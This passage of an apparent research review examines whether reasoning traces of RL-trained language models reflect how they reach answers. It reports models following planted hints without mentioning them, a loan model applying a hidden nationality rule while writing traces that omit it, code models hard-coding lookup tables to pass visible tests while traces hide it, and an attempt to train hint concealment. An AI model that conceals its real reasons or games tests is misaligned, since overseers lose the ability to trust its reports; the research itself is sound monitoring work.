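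To find out where the improvement came from, Zhu and colleagues identified a small part of the network's internal activity that distinguishes thinking mode from non-thinking mode. When they replaced that part with the values from the original model, 75% of the gain disappeared. Most of the improvement had come from reasoning that non-thinking mode was meant to exclude. Yu and colleagues' control is much less exposed to this problem, because it allowed no reasoning before the answer and Qwen2.5 had no separate thinking mode to return to.

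### What a low CIR can and cannot show

CIR is an average over the whole trace, so a short but important beginning has little effect on it when the rest of the trace is long. Suppose the model finishes the multiplication in the first tenth of its trace and spends the rest checking the result. If the probability of the final answer is 0.05 during that first tenth and 0.95 from then on, CIR is about 0.07. The trace would have a low score even though the model needed it to get the answer.

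Models trained to reason at length often keep writing long after they first reach their final answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after that point. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer. Its answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. A long ending could hide an early calculation, but this objection applies less to Yu and colleagues' low-scoring traces, such as a two-sentence plan for transforming a matrix that contains no early calculation.

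A model that is guessing can also have a low CIR. If it gives its final answer a probability of 0.2 both before and after the trace, CIR is zero, although the model never settled on an answer. Some of the tasks with low CIR also had low accuracy, so guesses may account for part of the result. Reporting the answer's probability before the trace alongside CIR would distinguish a confident early answer from a guess.

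Even a confident early answer doesn't prove that the trace is false. A model might work out internally that twelve pens make four groups and that four groups cost £8, and then write exactly that. Cutting the trace wouldn't change the answer, yet the trace would describe the calculation correctly. A low CIR shows that the model didn't need the written steps to produce that answer. Researchers need independent evidence of the computation to show that the steps misdescribe it.

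In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. They selected cases where the hint changed the model's answer and tracked the probability of the new answer through the trace. In two distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the probability often climbed during traces that never acknowledged the hint. Those traces influenced the answer but left out a reason for it. In larger models trained with reinforcement learning, the probability was high from the start and stayed roughly level, even when the trace credited the hint.

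CIR would rank these cases in the wrong order if we used it to measure honesty about the hint. It is better evidence of whether checking the written steps amounts to checking the process that produced the answer. For the matrix traces, checking the steps doesn't check that process, even if the plan happens to match what the network computed.

### Did training create the pattern?

Yu and colleagues measured the same model before and after training, which makes their study unusually informative here. Their counts don't support the idea that training generally pushes models towards post-hoc reasoning. CIR fell on 19 of 40 tasks, about what we would expect if rises and falls were equally likely. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved. Training worsened already poor traces on the eight low-scoring tasks they examined further, where CIR fell from roughly 0.1 to 0.05 and SR from about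 0.2 to below 0.1.

Theory suggests that a model's starting point matters. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, studied agents that can take "thought" actions, which earn no reward and don't change the outside world. They proved that whether reinforcement learning leads such an agent to think depends on its initial policy. If a model's early traces don't improve its chances of a right answer, an outcome reward provides no incentive to produce them.

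Instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they reason, even without further training. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared answers before and after reasoning on commonsense, law and science questions. Instruction-tuned models changed their answer in 25% of cases, models trained to reason with reinforcement learning in 24%, and distilled models in 65%. The first two figures do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they come from different models, and the reinforcement-learning models had 32 billion parameters each.

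*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests why such behaviour might persist. A model already confident in its answer gains little by working it out again. If it makes a mistake partway through the trace, returning to its first answer may even be the better policy, and an outcome-only reward would then favour ignoring the trace.

Training can also remove reasoning that was there at the start. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to read five proposed solutions to a mathematics problem and give the right answer. The responses quickly became shorter, and the reasoning trace was often just the placeholder text from the instructions. A version trained to answer without reasoning was only slightly less accurate.

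The task explains much of this. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter model was right 93.3% of the time, and in most of those cases it copied an answer from one of the proposals. Qi and colleagues point out that detailed reasoning is less useful when the prompt already contains several attempts. Their result shows that outcome-only training can remove an unneeded reasoning trace, even from a base model, but it provides little evidence about problems that a model must solve from scratch.

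Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, make a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two versions of mathematics problems, one with only the problem and one that also included the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. At intervals during training, they cut the model's reasoning traces off at several points, forced it to answer and recorded how often it earned the reward. The model scored high on this test if it could earn the reward from a small part of the trace.

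The score stayed flat throughout training on the ordinary problems, but rose sharply on the problems with disguised answers once the model began to use them. Both runs rewarded only the final answer, so that reward alone was not enough to make the model answer earlier. The difference came from the disguised answers, which made the reasoning unnecessary. Wang and colleagues also observed that models came to rely less on their traces when trained on multiple-choice questions and on a logic puzzle with a limited set of answers. They suspect that those models were guessing from the options, which may also partly explain the results on some ReasoningGym tasks.

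*Correlation or Causation* (2025), by contrast, reports that training with outcome rewards strengthened the causal links between reasoning and answers and reduced the influence of irrelevant features, with steady improvement during training. Yu and colleagues also saw both of their measures rise on a set of hard mathematics problems. These results are compatible with the declines on other tasks if the effect of training depends on whether the model can reach the answer without using the trace.

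Small models may have fewer ways than large ones to settle on an answer early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer while it was still reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the answer of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 almost immediately. For a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, their accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. R1's answers also became predictable only gradually when the questions were much harder science ones. The small models in this study learned from R1's outputs rather than through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of an outcome reward. The results suggest that a small model is not especially prone to settling its answer early,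 at least when the question draws on knowledge that a larger model is more likely to have.

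## Do small models rewarded for using a hint say that they use it?

A model that takes its answer from a hint in the prompt, as Wang and colleagues' model did, can answer with little use of its reasoning trace, but a faithful trace would still mention the hint. Small models that learn to use hints through reinforcement learning mostly don't mention them. But in the studies with the clearest before-and-after figures, the models mentioned hints about as rarely before training.

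### The cue test

In the cue test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue, such as the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", where A is wrong. They usually choose a wrong option for the cue because the model could reach the right answer by ordinary reasoning. If the model answers B without the cue and A with it, the cue probably changed the answer. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the trace and decides whether the model gave the cue as a reason.

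This comparison misses cases in which the model would have chosen the cued option anyway. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore compare two prompts whose cues point to different options and check whether the answer follows the cue both times. Let $f$ be the share of responses in which the cue decides the answer, and $v$ the share of those whose traces admit it. The share of all responses that use the cue without admitting it is then

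$$f(1-v)$$

The value of $v$ varies widely between models and cues. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the full-size DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of the professor cue 59% of the time. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the same model on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints.

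Small models vary as much in how often they acknowledge a hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint changed its answer to a difficult science question. By contrast, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters left the hint out at least 80% of the time. The judge used in that study caught only 31% of the mentions that human readers found, so the true rate of omission may be lower. Comparing a model before and after training therefore requires using the same hint and judge both times.

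### Rewards built to favour the cue

Turpin and colleagues made that comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 4,210 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. In 90% of the prompts, one of seven cues pointed to a wrong option, and the model earned a reward of 1 for choosing it. The other prompts had no cue, and the model earned the reward for choosing the right answer. In both cases, the reward depended on the model's answer and not on its reasoning trace.

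Training raised the share of answers decided by the cue from about 10% to more than 99%. Among those answers, the share in which the model admitted using the cue in its reasoning trace rose from 8% to 11%. Responses in which the model used the cue without admitting it rose from 9% of the total to 88%, entirely because the model used the cue more. If the admission rate had stayed at 8%, the final figure would have been about 91%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work by Chen and colleagues, in which outcome-based training increased the use of a misleading signal but not the tendency to mention it.

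Turpin and colleagues also tried two ways of preparing the model before reinforcement learning. In the first, they fine-tuned it on traces that a larger model had edited to say that the cue had determined the answer. In the second, called consistency training, they taught it to reason as if the cue were absent. Both used only two of the seven cues, and the results below are for the other five.

| Preparation | Cue use admitted, before and after RL | Unadmitted cue use as a share of all responses, before and after RL |
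|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| Training to admit cues | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

Consistency training made the model resist cues at first, but reinforcement learning undid this. Training the model to admit using cues didn't stop it from exploiting them either, but it made the exploitation visible, and reinforcement learning then made the admissions more common.

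GRPO's selection of rewarded responses could explain this. A response that names the cue as its reason will usually give the cued answer and earn the reward, so GRPO should favour it. But GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes. Multiplying the rates from before reinforcement learning suggests that the unprepared model wrote an admission in about 0.8% of its responses, while the model trained to admit cues did so in about 4.5%. If those admissions were spread evenly over the questions, a group of eight responses would contain at least one about 6% of the time for the unprepared model and 31% for the trained one.

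The model's admissions became less informative as training continued. Early on, it often said which answer the evidence otherwise supported, but later it tended to note only that there was a hint. It also came to say almost every time that the hint had influenced its answer. This was accurate by the end of training, when the hint decided nearly every answer, but it would cause false alarms in settings where the hint decided fewer of them.

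Arditi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, rewarded a model for following a hidden rule instead of a planted sentence. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject invented loan applications. They asked the model whether each applicant was likely to repay, but rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. A recommendation that matched this rule earned 2 points, and the model could earn another point for following the format and giving a valid recommendation.

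The model learned the rule within about 150 steps, despite a KL penalty, and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Nationality appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually where the model restated the application. It was never given as a reason. When a Canadian's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090, the model's reasoning described the gap as a minor concern. For an otherwise identical American, the model treated the same gap as a sign of financial strain and recommended rejection.

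These traces left out the real reason, but they still affected the recommendation. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt and had the model make a new recommendation from the old trace. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. When the model could add more reasoning first, the figure fell to 75%. A commenter on the study suggested that the model might decide from the nationality, write a trace that justifies the decision, and then read the decision back from that trace.

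Chat training may discourage a model from citing nationality, so Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other attributes, including age, occupation and education. The model learned nearly all of these rules, and how often it cited the attribute as a reason changed only modestly. It tended to cite the attribute more often if doing so had been associated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had been associated with wrong ones. Selection by success predicts this pattern, but the researchers call the results preliminary because it was hard to judge when a trace really used an attribute.

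In *Believe it or Not*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Singhal and Kumar tried to produce a model that conceals its use of hints. They used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 1B on multiple-choice questions. The trained model reached 98% accuracy with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace. A model this small can therefore rely heavily on a hint while writing plausible reasoning that omits it. The result doesn't show that training caused the omission, since the original model may never have mentioned hints either.

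Singhal and Kumar looked for what had changed inside the network using transcoders, separate networks that reproduce a model's internal computation from features that researchers can try to interpret. The transcoders were trained on the original Gemma, so where they reproduced the new model badly, GRPO had probably added something. The new computation was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features were active in the new model on every tested prompt but never in the original model. The transcoders' errors followed almost the same pattern whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971.

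Singhal and Kumar take the correlation as proof of a concealment mechanism that works the same way whatever the hint contains, but their other results make this doubtful. The hint-specific part of the change was about a tenth of the total, and the transcoders couldn't distinguish reading a hint from a harmless change of format. A change of format would occur with both right and wrong hints, so it alone could produce the high correlation.

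### Correct-answer rewards that a shortcut satisfies

Developers are more likely to reward right answers that a model can get by a shortcut than to reward wrong answers on purpose. Jia and colleagues studied this problem by training Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic problems, each with a number that "a Stanford professor guessed". The guess was right 75% of the time and the reward for a right answer was 1, so a model could earn the reward on about three-quarters of the problems by copying the guess.

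With standard GRPO, accuracy levelled off at about that point. As training went on, the model followed wrong guesses much more often, while the share of traces containing the guessed number stayed low and unstable. Jia and colleagues also changed the number in either the prompt or the trace to see which affected the answer more. The prompt's effect increasingly outweighed the trace's during training.

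In another experiment, they trained Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to repair faulty programs. The reward depended on passing tests shown in the prompt. Both models learned to write lookup tables, which list the expected output for each visible test. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. The traces almost never revealed the lookup table. A language-model judge found that traces revealed it less often as training went on, although the early rates are based on fewer cases because lookup tables were less common then.

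The clearest evidence that ordinary training can make a model less likely to mention the hints it follows comes from a run with no hints planted in the training problems, so the reward never favoured using them. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers, and tested it on 1,000 others with wrong hints added. The share of hint-following responses that mentioned the hint fell as training progressed. Part of the fall might reflect a change in which problems the model still needed help with.

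The UnfaithRL checkpoints would also allow a direct comparison of different rewards. They are versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and OLMo-2-1B trained with rewards for correctness, for following a cue, or for reporting its use.

### When the silence appears

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo 3 models at successive stages of training. Dhoot used these checkpoints to find when a model starts to follow hints and when it stops mentioning them. The test used 100 questions that the model could often answer unaided, taken from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each prompt included a wrong answer as a hint in a block of metadata, and each checkpoint gave 20 responses per question. Dhoot doesn't state the model's size.

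| Stage | Following the wrong hint | Leaving the hint out when following it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 10% of responses | Highest rate of the four |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nearly double the base rate | 43% |
| Preference training | Slightly lower | Above 50% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Lowest rate of the four | Little change |

The base model's failure to mention the hint was mostly a formatting problem. In 85% of the responses counted as concealing the hint, it rambled, often repeating the question. In the others, it gave its answer before the reasoning or wrote no reasoning at all. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata disagreed, and then chose the metadata's answer anyway. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, it often altered a number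 or reinterpreted the question in its reasoning so that the hinted answer seemed to follow.

OLMo 3's failure to mention hints became more common before the outcome-based stage and stayed about as common during it. A smaller test on 60 questions from another dataset suggested the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also had preference training, which may be why they mentioned cues so rarely at the start of the experiments above. Dhoot's result doesn't show what would happen if the reward favoured the hint, because OLMo 3's training wasn't designed to reward following hints.

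Most of the cues in these studies also require no reasoning to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven finished models and found that every one sometimes used simple hints without mentioning them. When using a hint required a calculation, the models rarely failed to mention it, except for a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. A model's failure to mention a simple hint, such as a professor's guess, is therefore weak evidence that it could hide a shortcut that takes several steps to work out.

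### Must a faithful trace name the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the cue test confuses an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. A network's computation is spread across many parts, so any short written account has to leave something out. They took traces that had failed the cue test and replaced each with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so those traces had contributed to the answers even though they didn't mention the hint.

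They also separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace. Let $x$ and $x_h$ be the question without and with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the traces that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

$$\text{direct}=p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with the original question and trace. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises the probability to 0.3, a direct effect of 0.2. Leaving the hint out but using the trace the model wrote after seeing it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, an indirect effect of 0.3. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models they tested, even when the trace never mentioned the hint.

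Their evidence from repeated sampling is weaker. When they drew 16 responses in which Gemma 3 4B followed the professor hint, at least one mentioned the hint close to 90% of the time. They take this to suggest that the model often leaves the hint out for lack of space. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 10% of its responses would do so at least once in 16 attempts with probability $1-0.9^{16}\approx0.81$, and someone who read a single response would usually find no mention of it. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference.

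Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, agree that a faithful trace needn't describe every computation, but they require it to disclose the critical causes of the answer, so that a reader can understand or predict what the model will do. By that standard, a trace can omit a hint that had a minor influence, but not one that decided the answer. The loan model's traces fail this standard, even though they strongly affected its recommendations, because a reader who believed them would expect a Canadian and an American with the same finances to receive the same recommendation, and would almost always be wrong.

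## Why do some traces mix languages, turn to gibberish or become empty?

The loan model's traces were fluent but misleading. Other training runs produce visibly flawed traces, which may mix Chinese words into English reasoning, contain strings of nonsense, or be empty. An outcome-only reward permits all three, but they seem to have different causes. Language mixing can spread because it accompanies right answers, while gibberish tends to appear when training becomes unstable. Empty traces appear when a model can earn its reward without reasoning. Neither the flaws nor their causes show whether the answer depends on the trace.

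### Mixing in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tracked language mixing across saved training checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1. Another group had trained this model with GRPO, starting from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that Dang and Ngo used. Li and colleagues had each checkpoint answer English questions from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They then compared the responses that mixed English and Chinese with those that used only one language.

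| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, single-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none left |

At step 0, the average score over all responses was 0.320. Mixed responses scored 0.118 above this average and single-language responses 0.039 below. If we treat the scores as success rates, the standard deviation is about 0.47, which gives an average advantage of +0.25 for mixed responses and −0.08 for single-language ones. GRPO would therefore make the mixed responses more likely, including their Chinese words, whether or not those words helped.

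Repeated selection can make an uncommon kind of response the most common one, as with the written steps in the parity task. If we retrained the model on only its successful responses and the two success rates stayed the same, the share of mixed-language responses would rise from 25% to 75% in five rounds. GRPO doesn't work in rounds like these, but it also pushes that share up.

This explanation doesn't fit the later checkpoints. At step 1,200, the single-language responses scored higher, so selection should have made mixing less common. Instead, every response was mixed by step 1,800.

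The reversal could easily be chance. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 64 responses per checkpoint, which would leave only nine single-language responses at step 1,200, with a combined score of 5.5 points. Half a point less would have lowered their average to 0.556, the same as the mixed responses. The gap at step 0 is not much more reliable, since it would vanish if the 16 mixed responses had earned 4.5 points instead of 7. The mixed responses did score higher at four checkpoints in a row, which is better evidence than any single checkpoint.

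The averages in the table also compare each response with all 64 responses, whereas GRPO compares it only with others to the same question. The test questions came from outside the training set, so mixing languages may have affected reward differently on the training problems. Once every response mixes languages, GRPO has no single-language response to reinforce.

Even when the share is 100%, each response may contain little mixing, because the detection rule counts a response as mixed after a single switch between English and Chinese. Li and colleagues claim that outcome-based training promotes mixing, but they call this claim preliminary.

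Dang and Ngo's runs are also a reason for caution. In the first, accuracy on problems from the AMC, another American mathematics competition, rose from 63% to 70% within 100 steps. It fell below 60% after step 200, when the unreadable and non-English text appeared. In a later run, they told the model to reply only in English but did not reward it for doing so, and its outputs still mixed languages after 200 steps.

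### Puzzles where mixed responses scored lower

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model on logic puzzles in which it had to work out which characters were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. They used REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, and average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. The puzzles and final answers were in English, but Chinese words gradually became more common in the reasoning during the first 1,800 training steps.

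Xie and colleagues found that responses containing certain words from other languages generally scored lower than those without them, and concluded that mixing languages harms reasoning. If so, it is puzzling that training made the Chinese words more common.

Differences in puzzle difficulty could reconcile the two findings. Suppose a model mixes languages mainly on hard puzzles and mixing helps slightly. The figures below are invented.

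| | Mixed responses | Right | Single-language responses | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| Hard puzzles | 500 | 225 (45%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| All puzzles | 600 | 320 (53%) | 1,400 | 1,010 (72%) |

Mixing languages raises the success rate by five points on both easy and hard puzzles, but mixed responses do far worse overall because most of them come from hard puzzles. Training would still favour mixing, since it compares each response only with other possible responses to the same puzzle.

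Some evidence supports the first assumption. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, gave twelve finished models the same type of puzzle in six languages. Mixing mostly increased with the number of characters in the puzzle, which determines how hard it is. But the DeepSeek models barely mixed languages on English puzzles, so the study only indirectly supports an explanation of Logic-RL.

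If difficulty does encourage mixing, the early Tina figures become more persuasive. Mixed responses should then score lower, but they scored higher.

A fairer test would compare mixed and single-language responses to the same question. *x1* (2026) comes closer by comparing a trained model's responses with those of the model it started from. On a set of multilingual competition problems, the net benefit was 0.85% where mixing had increased and 0.11% where it had decreased. On easier problems, the figures were 0.26% and 0.21%. These differences are small, and the mixing may not have caused them.

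Language mixing could also have harmed Xie and colleagues' model but spread anyway, as a side effect of updates that improved its reasoning in other ways. Xie and colleagues suggest that some Chinese words might put the network into a useful internal state, but they didn't test this. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on a great deal of Chinese, so it could readily produce Chinese words for training to reinforce.

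### Switching to a stronger language

The case for selection is stronger when a model starts in a language it handles badly. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) used GRPO to train instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K problems translated into five languages. When Llama 3.2 3B was trained on the Ukrainian problems, Ukrainian words fell from 83% of its text to 0.3% as English replaced them. Accuracy rose from 54% to 71%, most sharply between steps 100 and 250, as the language changed.

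Harder problems could trigger the switch from Korean to English. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B still wrote 94% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on the MATH500 problems reached 47%, compared with 27% without the harder problems. The model sometimes tried writing in English and solved the problems more reliably that way, so GRPO reinforced those attempts.

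Outcome-only training doesn't always have this effect. Llama 3.2 3B improved by 16 points on Thai problems and still wrote 84% of its words in Thai. Switching languages is therefore one way to earn more reward, and how much it helps depends on how much better the model reasons in the other language.

### The price of keeping to one language

If mixing languages helps, preventing it should lower accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, a much larger model, by blocking every English word when the question was in Chinese. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance examination, even though the model tended to switch to English on those questions when it was unrestricted.

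Blocking words can also disrupt a model that would otherwise have used them, so the 5.6 points may overstate the benefit of mixing. Li and colleagues then allowed or blocked one language switch at a time. In one set of 2,670 possible switches, about 76% made no difference to whether the answer was right, 14% helped and 10% hurt.

The language a model has to reason in can affect its accuracy a good deal. Wang and colleagues restricted the reasoning of distilled models with 14 to 70 billion parameters to particular scripts. On Hindi puzzles, requiring the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning, and requiring Hindi's own script gave the lowest accuracy. Changing the script gave no such benefit on English, French or Chinese puzzles.

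Developers who want readable traces usually add a reward for staying in one language. Training is then no longer outcome-only, because the reward also depends on the trace, though only on its language. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes how DeepSeek rewarded the share of tokens in the target language when it trained R1. R1's accuracy fell somewhat, while Mistral AI's Magistral became much more consistent in its language with minimal loss of accuracy.

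In small models, a language reward lowers accuracy more when the model would have gained more by switching languages. The reward almost completely stopped Llama's move from Ukrainian to English, but reduced the gain in accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B had little tendency to switch when trained on Korean GSM8K, and adding the reward lowered its accuracy on a general-knowledge test only from 31.5% to 31.0%. *Think Natively* (2025) tries to recover the lost accuracy by also rewarding reasoning that matches the model's English reasoning.

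A weak language reward may not be enough. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, trained models with 8 and 30 billion parameters to reason in Cantonese, using the reward

$$R=m_{\text{lang}}\;g_{\text{format}}\left(\tfrac12\,r_{\text{task}}+\tfrac12\,\bar r_{\text{aux}}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the score for the answer, and $\bar r_{\text{aux}}$ is the average of three scores, for trace length, answer length and signs of step-by-step reasoning. The format check $g_{\text{format}}$ is 0 or 1, and the language multiplier $m_{\text{lang}}$ ranges from 0 to 1. For a Cantonese question, $m_{\text{lang}}$ is 0 if the response is mostly in the Latin alphabet and at most 0.1 if it is in Mandarin-style written Chinese.

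The multiplication is meant to stop the model from increasing its reward by switching to a language in which it is more accurate. If language were a fourth score within $\bar r_{\text{aux}}$, it would make up one-eighth of the total reward, while the answer makes up half. Switching to English would then raise the expected reward whenever it raised accuracy by more than $0.125/0.5=25$ percentage points. The actual gap can be nearly that large. At one checkpoint, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 63.1% of mathematics problems in English and 38.4% of the same problems in Cantonese. With the multiplier, a response mostly in English gets no reward, even if the answer is right.

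Both models learned to reason in Cantonese, and this stage raised their average benchmark scores from 59.2 to 62.8 and from 64.2 to 73.2. Those scores were still 6.7 and 1.2 points below those of earlier versions that mostly reasoned in Mandarin-style Chinese. We can't attribute that shortfall to the language reward, because a fine-tuning stage in between had caused larger losses. The language requirement worked less well for programming problems, where the smaller model's multiplier levelled off at about 0.76.

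### Gibberish

*SimpleRL-Zoo*, the comparison of ten base models under zero RL, found that Mistral-7B-v0.1's responses grew longer during training, as did those of most of the other models. When the researchers read Mistral's responses, they found incoherent gibberish in several languages.

The share of responses that hit the length limit was a better warning of the problem than the average response length, which would not have revealed it. That share stayed below 5% for most of the models but was high for Mistral, and the length of the finished responses fluctuated widely.

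Gibberish that runs to the length limit usually contains no answer to reward, so training probably didn't reinforce it for producing correct answers. Unstable training is a more likely cause. In Dang and Ngo's work, unreadable text also appeared as responses grew longer again, in a run where many responses had hit the limit before reaching an answer.

Yet Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21% to 75%, and its average over all the tests from 5% to 19%. The right answers may have come mainly from coherent responses. Or the model may have been able to answer correctly despite the gibberish, in which case those traces were post-hoc or had no role at all. Counting the right answers among the unreadable responses would help distinguish these possibilities. If there were many, replacing the gibberish with filler of the same length would show whether the model was using it.

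### Empty traces and placeholders

A format reward is meant to make a model write its reasoning, but a program can check the tags much more easily than what is between them. With their early rules, Xie and colleagues saw the model:

- skip the reasoning section and answer directly;
- put its reasoning in the answer section;
- guess repeatedly without proper reasoning;
- add irrelevant nonsense to the answer;
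- return to reasoning after it had begun to answer;
- repeat the question, or write a phrase such as "thinking process here" instead of reasoning.

They also saw right answers in a form that the checker couldn't extract, so they required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, with genuine reasoning between the tags. A correctly formatted response then earned 1 point and a badly formatted one lost 1, with a further 2 points for a right answer. The tag rules are easy to enforce, but genuine reasoning is much harder to define, since a short, vague plan is neither blank nor a stock phrase.

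The stock phrase can come from the prompt. Yu and colleagues' prompt showed the required layout, with the words "reasoning process here" between the reasoning tags. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on futoshiki, a puzzle in which the player fills a grid with numbers that satisfy "greater than" and "less than" signs. By the end of training, the model's entire trace was "reasoning process here". Qi and colleagues' models similarly copied placeholders.

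The model can easily produce such a phrase because it is already in the prompt. The reward favours the model's usual reasoning over the placeholder only if that reasoning raises the success rate. Once every sampled response contains the placeholder, GRPO can't reinforce a better trace, even if one would have helped.

Futoshiki was one of the eight tasks on which Qwen2.5-3B was more accurate, on average, when it was first trained on enough worked traces. An empty trace therefore doesn't show that the puzzle needs no reasoning.

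Supervised training can also empty the traces. Before reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model on examples, and removed the reasoning from a quarter of them so that the model would keep its ability to answer directly. The model then wrote no reasoning in the trace in 64.5% of its responses, although in some cases it reasoned in the answer section instead. Their later format check rejects a trace that is blank or contains only "none", "null", "no reasoning" or a similar phrase. "Reasoning process here" is not one of the rejected phrases, so a model that copied it would pass the check, but would lose some of the auxiliary reward because the trace is so short.

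### Strange traces that matter and fluent ones that do not

A trace can look odd and still help produce the answer. In one example from the Ukrainian run, Llama reasoned in Ukrainian at step 100 and got the answer wrong, then reasoned in English at step 200 and got it right. Further training may explain part of the improvement, but the language reward's effect on accuracy suggests that switching to English also helped. The 5.6-point loss in QwQ-32B-Preview likewise suggests that the English words in its Chinese reasoning helped produce some of its answers.

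Mixing languages may even bring a trace closer to the model's internal processing. Wang and colleagues converted the activity at each layer into the word it made most likely. When a distilled 70-billion-parameter model read puzzles in Hindi, most layers yielded words in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. On harder puzzles, the Latin alphabet became more common in the layers and the written reasoning. The match concerns only the script, so it doesn't show that the network used the written steps. But it suggests that a trace entirely in Hindi could be further from the model's internal processing than a mixed one.

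By contrast, the sudoku and matrix traces that Yu and colleagues collected were in ordinary English, but their low CIR means that cutting them short barely changed the answers. A language reward would not have penalized these traces. Such a reward makes a trace easier to read, but a model could earn it by choosing an answer first and then explaining it in the required language.

Researchers could adapt the deletion and paraphrase tests for encoded reasoning to traces that mix languages. For an English trace with Chinese passages, they could delete those passages or translate them into English, then have the model answer again. If deletion changes the answer but translation doesn't, the model probably relied on the meaning of the passages, which a bilingual reader could have checked. If even an accurate translation changes the answer, the model may be relying on the particular words, and a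 bilingual reader could still miss their effect.

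## Does a KL penalty keep the reasoning faithful?

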